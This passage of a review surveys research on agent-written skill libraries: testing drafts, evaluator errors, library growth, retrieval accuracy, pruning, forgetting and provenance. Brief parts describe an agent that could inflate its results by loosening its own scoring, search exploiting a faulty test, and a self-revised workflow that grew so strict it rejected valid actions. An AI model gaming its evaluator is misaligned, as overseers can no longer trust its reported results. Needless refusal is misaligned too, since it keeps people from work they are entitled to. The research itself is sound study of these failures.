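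An earlier version of the paper had a milder result. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites it as covering 86 tasks and finding no average benefit from self-written skills. According to *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the agent in that version wrote one to five documents in a single pass and went straight on to the task. Both the procedure and the set of tasks have since changed, so the two versions' figures don't measure the same thing.

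The switch to skill-creator probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried both procedures with one model, which scored 30.6% without skills, 32.0% with the single pass and 34.1% with skill-creator. They told the agent that skills were available and had it solve the task in a separate session, which may have avoided two of the three causes. The size of the penalty depends on such details. The lack of a substantial benefit is more consistent and also appeared in finance. Bek and colleagues measured a mean score of 0.366 without skills and 0.371 with self-written ones, which used about twice as many tokens. Curated skills reached 0.528, but they came with working finance tools that the other two conditions lacked.

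More recent systems produce useful agent-written skills by testing each draft and revising it, although earlier results suggested that agents couldn't write such skills for themselves.

In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a skill, diagnoses what went wrong, then writes and runs one or two revised candidates. A reviewer with a separate context, which sees the old and new skills and the evidence but not the agent's reasoning, then checks the candidates. It rejects any that make no substantive change, that the agent never loads, or that are unusable as written, because any improvement in their scores could only be due to chance. The search stops after at most four candidates per skill.

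CoEvoSkills pairs a model that writes skills with another that writes tests. The tester receives the task, its inputs and the output, but not the skill or the writer's reasoning. When a test fails, the tester returns a diagnosis and the writer revises the skill. When all the tester's tests pass, the system runs the task's hidden tests and reports only pass or fail to the writer. If the result is a fail, the tester writes harder tests. The system can run the hidden tests up to five times.

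| Pass rate on SkillsBench tasks | CoEvoSkills experiment (Claude Opus 4.6) | Skill∞ experiment (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without skill-creator | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Self-written with skill-creator | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Human-curated | 53.5% | 56.4% |
| The tested system | 71.1% | 60.7% |

Both systems beat the human-curated skills. When CoEvoSkills removed the tester, the writer still had five attempts and learned whether each had passed, but the pass rate fell to 41.1%. An agent that read the same background documents but wrote no skill reached 42.4%. These are single runs, but they suggest that repeated attempts barely help unless the writer learns why it failed.

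The comparison with human authors is less fair than it looks. CoEvoSkills wrote a separate skill for each task, practised on that task and consulted its hidden tests, whereas the human authors wrote for a class of problems. Its 71.1% shows that an agent can write a skill that works on a task it has practised, but not whether the skill would help with the next task in the same field.

Curated skills written by people also did better in some fields. With Skill∞, the agent passed 92% of trials in mathematics, against 40% with curated skills, but it passed fewer in finance (26.7% against 37.8%), cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%) and natural science (57.1% against 67.1%). Trial and error may be a poor way to discover facts that specialists in these fields already know.

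The procedure that Skill∞ follows is itself a skill, and the system can revise it like any other. Revising it raised the overall pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. Tao and colleagues credit a stricter standard of evidence that the agent wrote into the procedure. A fix now passes only if a run shows progress on the failure in question, not if the skill merely mentions that failure. The agent may rewrite any part of the procedure, including the instructions for review, but it can't alter the scoring, because the easiest way to improve its results would then be to make the scoring more generous.

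### When the test is wrong

A gate is only as reliable as its evaluator, the test or judge that decides what passes. If the evaluator accepts a particular wrong answer, a system that keeps searching for skills that pass will tend to find skills that produce it.

In CoEvoSkills, the tester wrongly accepted a skill and later wrongly rejected an answer on the same task, which was to find a planet's orbital period from the changing brightness of its star. The hidden tests required five correct decimal places. The tester had no access to this requirement and allowed an error of 1%, so a skill passed all 15 of the tester's tests but failed one of the four hidden ones. Later the tester calculated a period of 3.24158 days and rejected the agent's answer of 3.24156, which was more accurate. The hidden tests resolved the disagreement, but a deployed agent rarely has such tests.

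*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluator before searching for a better workflow, and keeps it fixed until the search is over. Otherwise, a workflow might score higher than its predecessor because the test had become easier. To build the evaluator for a task such as reorganising a folder, one model describes several possible end states, including correct ones, wrong ones and near misses. A second model then writes a program that has to tell them apart.

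Freezing the evaluator keeps the scores comparable but preserves any mistake in it for the whole search. VeriEvolve therefore revises the evaluator between searches. It compares an end state that the evaluator accepted from a weak model with one from a stronger model, and turns relevant differences into new test cases. The revised evaluator must judge these cases correctly and keep every earlier verdict.

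With the search, a weaker model, GLM-5.2, solved 18 of 30 file-management tasks, up from 6. The evaluators accepted 21 distinct end states from this model, of which 3 were wrong, and revision removed all three errors. But the benchmark's own human-written checks had identified those errors and had also determined which evaluators were good enough to use. Li, Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge that a team without such checks would need another way to notice a mistake.

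The other response is to keep retesting skills already in the library, since they may have been added on weak evidence or become outdated. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a set of checks on what the agent should visibly do, and numbers the versions of both the skill and its checks. After each run, the system compares the results of the checks with the actual outcome. The checks may be too loose if they pass a run that failed, or too strict if they reject one that succeeded.

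A disagreement between the checks and a run's outcome prompts a revision, which the system tests on stored evidence from earlier runs. The revision must not increase the share of runs with such disagreements or the share of successful runs that the checks reject. It also must not lower the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed ones.

Take three stored runs of the install skill. In March, installing 2.3 failed and installing 1.9 succeeded. In June, installing 2.3 succeeded.

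| Check | Runs with disagreement | Successful runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version starts with 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |
| Any version will do | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 |
| The file permits the version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |

The June run contradicts the original check. Dropping the restriction altogether would fix that run, but the system would reject this revision because it lowers balanced accuracy. The system would accept the check that reads the file.

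Skill-V succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, with its test on stored evidence and on 75.0% without it. Without the test, it made 46 revisions instead of 10, and 9 of the 46 worsened at least one of the three measures. A version that added skills after failures but never revised old ones succeeded on 68.8% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed.

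These gaps overstate what the library contributed, because Ma and colleagues trained the model's weights at the same time. In a cleaner comparison, they fixed the trained weights and changed only the library. The agent succeeded on 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the revised one. The 6.3-point difference between the two libraries is a fairer estimate of what the additions and revisions achieved.

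Skill-V can retest its skills this way because ALFWorld reliably reports whether each task succeeded. The nearest equivalent in the coding project is its test suite. This would catch a version of plotlib that breaks the build, but not one that draws the charts slightly wrong, unless a developer had written a test for that.

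## What happens as the library grows

An artifact can pass its tests and still make the agent worse, because each addition is one more thing to search and compare on tasks where it is no use. AI researchers met this problem in the 1980s with *explanation-based learning*, in which a program solves a problem, works out why the solution succeeded, and saves the explanation as a general rule. A rule could spare the program a long search later, but the program had to keep checking whether each rule applied. With enough rules, the checking could take longer than the searching it replaced. Steven Minton, who studied this in a planning program called PRODIGY, called it the *utility problem* and valued each rule as follows:

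utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

Even a correct rule has negative utility if it rarely applies and is slow to check. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom also found this problem in Soar, a cognitive architecture that learns its own rules. Some of the learned rules, which they called "expensive chunks", slowed the system down.

For an LLM agent, the main problem is usually confusion between skills. Suppose the coding agent's library has a skill for installing packages, and over the summer the agent adds others for updating packages, setting up projects and repairing broken builds. It may then open the wrong skill or fill its context window with an irrelevant one. If two skills do the same job, a developer may correct one and miss the other. And if a skill from March specifies plotlib 1.x while one from June specifies 2.x, a search may return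 both, and they will conflict even though each was correct when it was added.

### Choosing from a longer list

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often a model picks the right skill as the list gets longer. Li wrote 200 short skills in eight areas, such as mathematics and translation. The model received a list of names and one-line descriptions, along with a task meant to match exactly one of them, and had to name that skill. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were both right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. This curve fits the results well:

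accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the length at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The value of κ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini declines fairly smoothly, from about 90% at 20 skills to 72% at 50 and 48% at 92, although Li calls the pattern a phase transition. A designer therefore can't rely on keeping the library below a certain size to avoid any loss of accuracy.

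Similarity between skills seems to matter more than their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were always right. When Li replaced half of them with similar skills, such as one for averaging numbers beside one for adding them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Longer instructions for each skill made no clear difference. A description such as "manages packages" is therefore poor because it could fit several skills.

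Li also tried *hierarchical routing*, in which the model first picks a group of related skills and then picks one from that group. With 60 or more skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But the test library was built from clear-cut groups of three similar skills. In a real library, someone has to decide how to group the skills, and if the model picks the wrong group, it can't pick the right skill.

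These figures probably overstate the harm to an agent's work. In the routing test, the skills in a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct even though the other might have worked. Both models are also old, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

### Searching 34,000 skills

Agents also need to find skills before choosing between them. SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark for software engineering, avoid this problem by giving the agent suitable skills directly. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that the skills in SkillsBench also fit its tasks unrealistically well. For example, one task is to identify days of flooding at river stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days.

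They collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated, with distractors added | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Found by searching the pool, including the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
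| Found by searching the pool, without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The benefit to Claude shrank from 20 points to 3. Claude lost about 4 points when it could choose which skills to load, and another 8 when distractors were added. The loss from distractors is worrying because the agent had only five skills to consider. A library can therefore cause trouble without filling the context window, if a search returns a few plausible but unhelpful skills. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs without distractors and in 31% with them. Qwen's largest drop instead came when it could choose which skills to load, and it scored slightly higher with distractors.

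Searching the pool added another source of error. In the best method, the agent wrote several queries and inspected the results. This placed an average of 65.5% of a task's curated skills in the top five, compared with 47% for a single search using the task description.

Without the curated skills, Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower than with no skills at all. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. This is plausible, but the gaps were only one or two points and could be due to chance, since each score comes from 252 runs. Claude's three-point gain is also uncertain.

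One remedy is to rewrite the retrieved skills for the task. The agent first tries the task, decides which skills helped, and combines their useful parts into a new skill for its real attempt. When the pool included the curated skills, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude's score barely changed (38.4% before and 37.9% after), so rewriting couldn't make up for missing knowledge. The method requires an extra attempt at every task, and some of Claude's gain may have come from that extra attempt rather than from the rewritten skills.

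Agents may often load a skill that doesn't help them. When they could choose among the curated skills, Kimi loaded at least one in 86% of runs and Claude in only 62%. Telling Kimi to load them all barely changed its pass rate, which was 38.5% instead of 38.9%. Li's survey similarly reports that high rates of use on SkillFlow-Bench, which tests how agents discover, repair and reuse skills over a series of tasks, did not necessarily mean that the skills were useful. A team that judges its library by how often agents open each file could keep many files that don't help.

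### Merging and pruning

The obvious response to a crowded library is to tidy it. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a system that does this automatically. After every ten tasks, it compares successful and failed runs and extracts *patterns*. A pattern is either a skill or a subagent, a separate agent with its own memory for a job such as booking hotels. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and so on, the system scores every pattern:

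score = s/(u + 0.01) × log(1 + u) × (1 + u/(r + 0.01))

Here r is how often a search retrieved the pattern, u is how often the agent used it, and s is how many of those uses succeeded. The three factors give higher scores to patterns that succeed, that the agent uses often, and that searches return only when the agent needs them. The system then deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of patterns.

Like Minton's formula, this one favours artifacts that the agent uses often, but it doesn't subtract a cost. With natural logarithms, a pattern that the agent retrieved 60 times and used 50 times, with 40 successes, scores about 5.8. One retrieved and used twice, with two successes, scores about 2.2, and one never used scores zero. A skill for a rare emergency could therefore easily be among the first deleted. The fixed percentage is also crude, because the system deletes a fifth of the library whether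 every pattern is good or most are bad.

The score depends on knowing what the agent used, so AutoRefine has a separate model check each run. For comparison, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses an adaptation of AutoRefine that instead counts each time a skill appears in the prompt, so a skill that the agent ignored can receive credit for a success.

To remove duplicates, AutoRefine looks for pairs of patterns of the same type whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. A model then checks whether the two patterns address the same subtask, have compatible steps and apply in overlapping situations. If so, it writes a merged version, and the system adds the two usage records together. The merged version therefore starts with a usage record that comes entirely from the two original patterns, which is a good reason to test it like any other candidate.

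Qiu and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 180 travel-planning tasks:

| Version | Plans that passed | Patterns stored | Share of retrieved patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.6% | about 24 | 0.71 |
| No pruning or merging | 31.1% | 108 | 0.08 |
| Patterns extracted from one task at a time | 18.3% | 58 | 0.28 |

Without upkeep, the library grew 4.5 times as large, and the agent used only 8% of what it retrieved. The pass rate fell by the equivalent of only eight of the 180 tasks, so the agent apparently ignored most of the clutter. The version that learned from single tasks did far worse with about half as many patterns, so a library's quality seems to matter more than its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this version's patterns were too specific to the tasks they came from.

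However, pruning and merging the library lowered the system's score from 44.4% to 38.9% on requirements stated in the user's request, such as a budget or a room that allows pets. Qiu and colleagues think the larger, unpruned library sometimes held a useful pattern for an unusual case.

### Forgetting with a frozen model

Training a model on new tasks can damage its performance on old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Storing lessons outside a frozen model protects the weights from this, but the agent as a whole can still lose abilities.

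Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, define this loss in a way that applies to any part of an agent that changes. If R is that part, such as its library, *capability erosion* occurs at step t when

L_old(Rₜ) > L_old(Rₜ₋₁)

where L_old is the average loss, a measure of error, on earlier kinds of task. The definition requires only that the agent gets worse at its old tasks, and doesn't depend on whether the old lessons still exist.

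In the clearest test, an agent kept a store of notes on how to solve mathematics problems. After learning one kind of problem, it updated its notes while working on another. Average accuracy on the old kind fell from 83.9% to 81.6% across six combinations of model and topic. The loss was small, but it occurred with no change to the model's weights. New notes can push out old ones or compete with them when the agent searches the store.

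Their remedy, called Capability-Preserving Evolution, adds a penalty for disturbing what already works:

Rₜ = the R that minimises Lₜ(R) + λΩ(R, Rₜ₋₁)

Lₜ is the loss on the new tasks, Ω measures how much the update disturbs useful older material, and λ sets how heavily that disturbance counts. The paper's mathematical argument for the method assumes that R can change smoothly, as weights do. For a library of text files, the formula is more of an analogy, and the method consists of practical rules. In the test with notes, the system protected entries that had repeatedly contributed to answers the agent judged correct, and accuracy on the old problems fell only to 83.3%.

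Yu and colleagues also tested a library limited to 30 skills. The ordinary version deleted the least-used skill whenever the library was full. The preserving version merged related skills and protected those with a good record. After learning algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, it scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than the ordinary version on each subject. The largest gains were in number theory, the most recent subject, so the method may have improved the library generally as well as reducing forgetting. A higher limit would also save old skills, but the agent would have more skills to search.

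The largest differences came from workflows for customer service. The agent started with a workflow for simple requests and revised it using failures on complex ones. It tended to add another check after each failure, until the workflow rejected valid actions because they looked slightly unusual. With this workflow, the agent solved 41.8% of simple requests, against 52.8% with a version whose revisions had to keep the original workflow's goals and limits. That version also did better on complex requests (33.4% against 23.9%). There were only 68 simple requests, so the difference there is eight tasks.

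An agent can also forget an artifact whose file is intact. If no search returns the skill for installing packages, the skill affects the agent's next action no more than a deleted file would. But a clearer description or a rebuilt index can easily restore the whole skill, whereas a model that has lost an ability usually needs more training. Merging artifacts can do more lasting damage, because the merged text may omit a detail that survives only in an old version. So external storage can make forgetting reversible if the team keeps old versions and notices the loss, which requires them to keep testing the agent on old tasks.

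### Testing whether saved experience helps

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that keep their experience with agents that don't. The tasks come in long series, and later tasks may depend on rules, files or methods from earlier ones. Each agent worked under three conditions. In *Reset*, it started every task afresh. In *Frozen*, it kept its files and other saved state but didn't run a separate learning step between tasks. In *Evolving*, it could also update its memory, skills or harness after each task if it had a way to do so.

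Agents clearly did better on tasks that required remembering facts and rules when they kept their state. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the model, all five agents scored higher on these tasks under Frozen than under Reset, and OpenCode's score rose from 45.3 to 81.7 out of 100. On tasks that tested skills such as programming and data analysis, keeping state made almost no difference for three of the five agents.

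The benefit of learning between tasks is much harder to establish. These are the average scores on 144 skill-based tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model:

| Agent | Learning step between tasks | Reset | Frozen | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Available, but no recorded changes | 47.8 | 51.1 | 65.0 |
| Prime Agent | Frequent changes | 56.3 | 52.6 | 67.4 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | Frequent changes | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.6 |
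| OpenCode | None | 59.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness | None | 64.3 | 72.9 | 80.6 |

All five did better under Evolving than under Frozen. But OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness had no learning step, and Hermes recorded no changes to its memory or skills. These three still gained 6 to 14 points, so differences of that size can occur without learning between tasks. The runs also used several software versions and unequal budgets, and Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to learning. Prime Agent's gain of almost 15 points is therefore weak evidence that its updates helped.

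Averages over a whole series can also hide what happens at the end, when the agent has had the most time to learn. Adaptive Auto-Harness gained only 1.2 points overall, but 13.3 points on 30 final tasks it hadn't seen before. With GLM-5.3 as the model, ZCode, an agent with no learning step, gained 6 points overall but none on the final tasks.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing a lesson more directly by running the final tasks with and without it under the same budget. FlowEvo similarly withholds a skill on some tasks. For the coding agent, this would mean installing packages in two otherwise identical copies of the project, one with the install skill and one without. If the agent does equally well in both, the skill isn't helping with that task, even if the agent opens it often.

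## Provenance and how much of it must be kept

Comparing runs with and without a skill can show that the skill does harm, but developers must still find where the fault came from and what else shares it. Suppose the install skill contains a wrong step. The agent may have learned it from one misleading run, and a setup script and a prompt template may now contain it too. The *provenance* of an artifact is the record of the sources, runs, tests and edits that produced it. Developers can trace this record back to the cause of a fault and forward to everything built on the faulty artifact.

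### Four questions about one skill

A developer who finds the wrong step would want to know:

- who edited the skill
- which run gave rise to the edit
- which test admitted it
- which other artifacts the skill rests on.

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, reliably records who made each edit, when they made it and exactly how the text changed. It includes the run and the test result only if someone adds them to the accompanying message. Git also stores both the install skill and the permitted-versions file without recording that one depends on the other.

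Zhang and colleagues point out that Git can restore every file in a project to an earlier state but doesn't identify which files the harness selected for the model. Their system gives each selection its own identifier, so a run can log exactly which versions it received.

Several other designs are meant to fill these gaps. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a "Skill-BOM", named after the bill of materials that lists a manufactured product's parts. For each run, the Skill-BOM lists the relevant skills, their versions, and whether the harness offered, activated or excluded each one. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes how Zep, a service that learns skills from agents' runs, keeps separate records for runs, skills, skill versions and skill uses.

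*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious system, which uses one graph to connect each skill with its source documents, runs, tests, versions and dependencies. The system turned 99 of 125 source materials into skills, and the team followed one skill from creation to retirement. They didn't test whether the graph helped anyone find or fix a fault.

People or programs can also falsify a provenance record. *MAIF* (Narajala, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing every entry and linking it to the one before, so that any later change breaks the chain. This protects an entry once it is written, but an entry that was false from the start still has a valid signature. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of such protection.

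### Using a source and deriving something from it

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, is a general vocabulary for provenance. It describes *entities*, such as files; *activities*, which use and generate entities; and *agents*, the people, organisations or programs responsible. In these terms, revising the install skill is an activity that used the old skill and an error message to generate the new skill. The developer who approved the edit and the program that wrote it are both agents.

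The standard separates use from derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the activity used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. W3C leaves open how to decide such cases. They come up often with LLM agents, because an agent may read twenty files before it writes a skill. The harness can log all twenty, but a reader can't tell from the log which ones shaped the skill.

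Database researchers can be more exact about provenance because a query specifies how its result follows from the data. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished between *where-provenance*, the place a value came from, and *why-provenance*, the source data that accounts for a result's presence.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate this with a travel website. A query asks for every agency that offers boat tours, with its phone number. BayTours appears in the answer because its agency record, t₁, matches two boat tours, t₅ to Santa Cruz and t₆ to Monterey. The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone field in t₁. The why-provenance of the whole entry is

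{{t₁, t₅}, {t₁, t₆}}

Each inner set is a *witness*, meaning that it is enough by itself to put BayTours in the answer. An older method, lineage, lists all three records together. With only the lineage, someone who deleted the Monterey tour would have to check whether BayTours still belonged in the answer. The witnesses show that it does, because t₁ and t₅ remain.

### Work as a graph of steps

A team can also build the record into the way an agent works. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, call this *execution lineage*. Each step declares which earlier artifacts it may read, and the harness gives it nothing else from earlier steps. The steps form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from inputs to outputs and never loop back. Each step v has an identity

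k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u})

where h is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, σ_v is the step's specification, x_v is a fingerprint of its inputs, and the k_u are the identities of the steps immediately before it. If k_v is the same as in an earlier run, the harness reuses the stored output. If it has changed, the harness reruns that step and everything downstream, and leaves the other branches alone.

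Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, with three runs per condition. In one task, the only new material was about staff recruitment, which was irrelevant to the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in every run. An ordinary agent loop, which received the old memo and the current sources, rewrote the memo every time and added recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the loop also received a note of what had changed, it added recruitment material in all three. The graph system used 382 input tokens and the loops about 11,700.

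In the other task, someone edited the recommendation criteria to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year. All the final memos included this requirement, but the loops' memos scored only 0.50 for consistency with the stored intermediate documents, while the graph system's scored 1.00. The graph system was slower on this task, taking 74 seconds compared with 31 to 39 for the loops.

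The result on recruitment follows almost directly from the design, since a harness with the right graph would not change the memo. It shows how useful a correct graph is, but not how hard it is to get one. If the graph had lacked an arrow from the criteria to the memo, the harness would have kept an outdated memo without warning.

The formula can also cause unnecessary reruns. A step's identity depends on the identities of earlier steps, so changing one source forces every step that depends on it to rerun, even if the first rerun gives the same output as before.

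### Which conclusions need repair

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent needs its complete lineage to find conclusions that have become wrong. They studied a simpler case than a library of skills. An agent stores facts and draws yes-or-no conclusions from them, and someone later corrects a fact.

Suppose a coding agent needs a developer's approval to install any package that is new to the project (A) or handles passwords (B). Its notes list both as true for one package, so it stores the conclusion "approval needed". A developer then corrects A, because the project already uses the package. The conclusion depended on A, but it is still right because of B.

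For any corrected fact, Chae and colleagues define three sets of stored conclusions:

- *Structural descendants* depended on the fact when the agent formed them, directly or through other conclusions.
- *Update-sensitive descendants* are structural descendants whose correct answer changes with the correction.
- *Stale descendants* are structural descendants whose stored answer is wrong after the correction.

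"Approval needed" is a structural descendant of A but belongs to neither of the other sets. Update-sensitive and stale descendants can differ because the model may have made a mistake when it first answered. These are the possible cases for "A or B" when A changes from true to false:

| B | Stored answer | Update-sensitive | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | No |
| False | Yes | Yes | Yes |
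| True | No, by mistake | No | Yes |
| False | No, by mistake | Yes | No |

In the last row, the old mistake happens to match the new correct answer. Only stale conclusions need repair.

A *certificate* is a set of inputs whose values force the stored answer, whatever the other inputs are. It is much like a witness in a database. When A and B are both true, A alone is a certificate for "yes", and so is B.

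The agent avoids keeping a stale answer whether it records only the link from B or only the link from A. If it records only the link from B, correcting A doesn't trigger a check, but the answer is still right. If someone later corrects B to false, the agent follows the link, checks both inputs again and changes the answer to "no". If it records only the link from A, correcting A triggers an unnecessary check, and the answer stays "yes" with B as its new certificate.

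A *but-for* test, which records an input only if changing it alone would change the answer, can miss inputs that the answer depends on. Suppose A and B are both true, and either is enough to require approval. Changing just one wouldn't change the answer, so the agent records no link to either. If someone later corrects both to false, "approval needed" stays in memory even though it is now wrong.

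### The two propositions

The first proposition concerns *unate* rules, in which each input can push the answer in only one direction. "A or B" is unate, unlike "exactly one of A and B". A *value-agreement* record keeps only the inputs that push towards the stored answer. If only one fact changes and every stored answer was correct beforehand, the links in this record lead from that fact to every update-sensitive conclusion. This is because a "yes" can become a "no" only if at least one input pushing towards "yes" has changed.

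The second proposition covers any deterministic rules whose inputs have finitely many possible values, and any series of corrections, including several at once. It guarantees that every stored conclusion matches the current facts after each repair, on these conditions:

1. The rules and dependencies stay fixed.
2. The agent worked out each answer correctly from its stored inputs.
3. The recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate.
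4. Each repair recomputes every conclusion it reaches, in order, from all of that conclusion's inputs, and records a new certificate.

The proof has two cases. A conclusion that the repair doesn't reach keeps the same answer, because the inputs in its certificate can't have changed and still force that answer. If one had changed, a link would have led the repair to the conclusion. If the repair does reach a conclusion, the agent recomputes it from inputs that are already correct, because it works through the conclusions in order.

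The fourth condition matters because a certificate is enough to find the stale conclusions, but the agent needs the full list of inputs to fix them. In the experiments, each conclusion had a written rule that named its inputs, so the list was always available. A skill written in prose usually has no such rule, so a team that kept only certificates for its skills might know which skills to redo without knowing which inputs to use.

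### Half the lineage

The main experiment used 50 simulated episodes. In each, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong. The experimenters corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. Meanwhile, a model answered questions under rules such as "at least two of these four". It stored the answers and used them to answer further questions, in chains one to five levels deep. A separate model saw each conclusion, its rule and the contents of memory, and selected the items that supported the conclusion.

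This record covered less of the lineage as the chains grew longer, falling from 68% of structural descendants at depth 1 to about half at depth 5. But it covered 95% to 100% of the stale conclusions at every depth. Only about a quarter of the structural descendants were stale, so much of the complete lineage led to conclusions that were still right.

To find out whether any half of the lineage would do, Chae and colleagues also built random records. These had the same numbers of correct and incorrect links for each conclusion as the model's record. The ranges below cover two answering models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash, over all five depths:

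| Links recorded | True links kept | Stale conclusions reached | Recomputations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 100% | 100% | 8.2 |
| Chosen by a model | 69% | 98–100% | 5.9–6.0 |
| Value agreement | 68% | 97–100% | 5.7–5.8 |
| But-for | 42–43% | 83–85% | 3.3 |
| Random, matched to the model's | 69% | 66–68% | 6.2–6.3 |

So the agent's choice of which links to keep matters a great deal. When the repairs ran live, the model's links included a certificate for more than 99.8% of the conclusions the agent had worked out correctly, compared with about 62% for random links. Records that included certificates required 44% to 57% fewer recomputations than the complete lineage, with nearly the same final accuracy. A second attributing model kept 78% of the true links, but it found no more stale conclusions and caused almost one extra recomputation per episode.

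However, the main attributing model used about 102,000 tokens per episode to choose the links, far more than the roughly 2,100 to 2,500 that the shorter repairs saved. Even a full repair needed fewer than 6,000 tokens. A separate attributing model therefore makes sense only if recomputing takes a lot of time or compute, for example if each repair means running a long test suite. If the rule is known exactly, an ordinary program can log the links in about two milliseconds per episode.

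The saving also depends on how much spare support each conclusion has. A sum has none, because its only certificate is the full set of inputs. For a group of rules that weren't unate, such as "exactly two of these four", value agreement reached 41% to 42% of stale conclusions. The model's links reached at least 99%, but they had to cover more of the lineage, so recomputations fell only from 10.2 to about 8.6.

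### Where the saving nearly disappears

Chae and colleagues then used MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent reads a long series of facts, some of which replace earlier ones. Its questions require chains of lookups. To find the country where a company's founder was born, for instance, an agent has to identify the founder, then the birthplace, then the country. Each lookup depends on the one before, so if one fact is missing, no other fact can support the answer.

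When a fact changed, 94% to 100% of the stored intermediate answers that depended on it changed too, so repairs could skip very few of them. Repairs based on a model's links needed 0.42 to 0.56 recomputations per question, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for those based on the complete path. This small difference is hardly an advantage, because the model's links missed 2% to 25% of the stale answers. Final accuracy was still within two percentage points of that with the complete path, perhaps because the corrected facts were also in memory.

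Many skills probably resemble these lookups more than they resemble "A or B". The install skill needs the right file, file format and command, and it fails if any of them changes. Prose makes this worse because, as Chae and colleagues note, a text with several claims needs a certificate for each one. A SKILL.md file with ten instructions therefore depends on the sources of all ten. Storing the instructions separately would narrow the search after a correction. Otherwise, it is sensible for a team to keep the complete list of inputs for each skill, especially since a harness can log the files it loads with almost no overhead.

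### Parents that no record lists

All of these methods fail if the relevant link was never written down. Chae and colleagues measured this by removing true links at random from a complete record, and compared it with adding false ones:

| Change to the record | Stale conclusions reached | Recomputations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0 |
| 10% of true links removed | 85% | 8.4 |
| 25% of true links removed | 60–61% | 6.5 |
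| 50% of true links removed | 37% | 4.1 |
| False links added at the 50% setting | 100% | 18.1 |

It is safer to log too much provenance than too little, because missing links leave errors in place, while false ones only waste effort. But a harness can log only what passes through it. If a developer forbids version 2 because of a conversation with a customer, and the agent receives only the rule, the log can't include the conversation that led to it.

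A model can try to reconstruct missing links, but the experiment made this unusually easy by giving the attributing model an explicit rule and a complete list of candidates. In real work, a model rarely has either. Wang and colleagues also warn that influence differs from support. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, so a log of what influenced the agent doesn't establish that the evidence justified its decision.

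An attributing model has to account for the answer the agent actually gave, even when that answer is wrong. In one case from the experiment, a rule required at least two of four conditions. Two were true, so the correct answer was "yes", but the answering model stored "no". The attributing model named the two false conditions as support for the "no". One of them later turned out to be true, so the repair reached the stored answer and corrected it. If the attributing model had worked out the right answer and named the two true conditions as support for "yes", the mistake would have stayed in memory.

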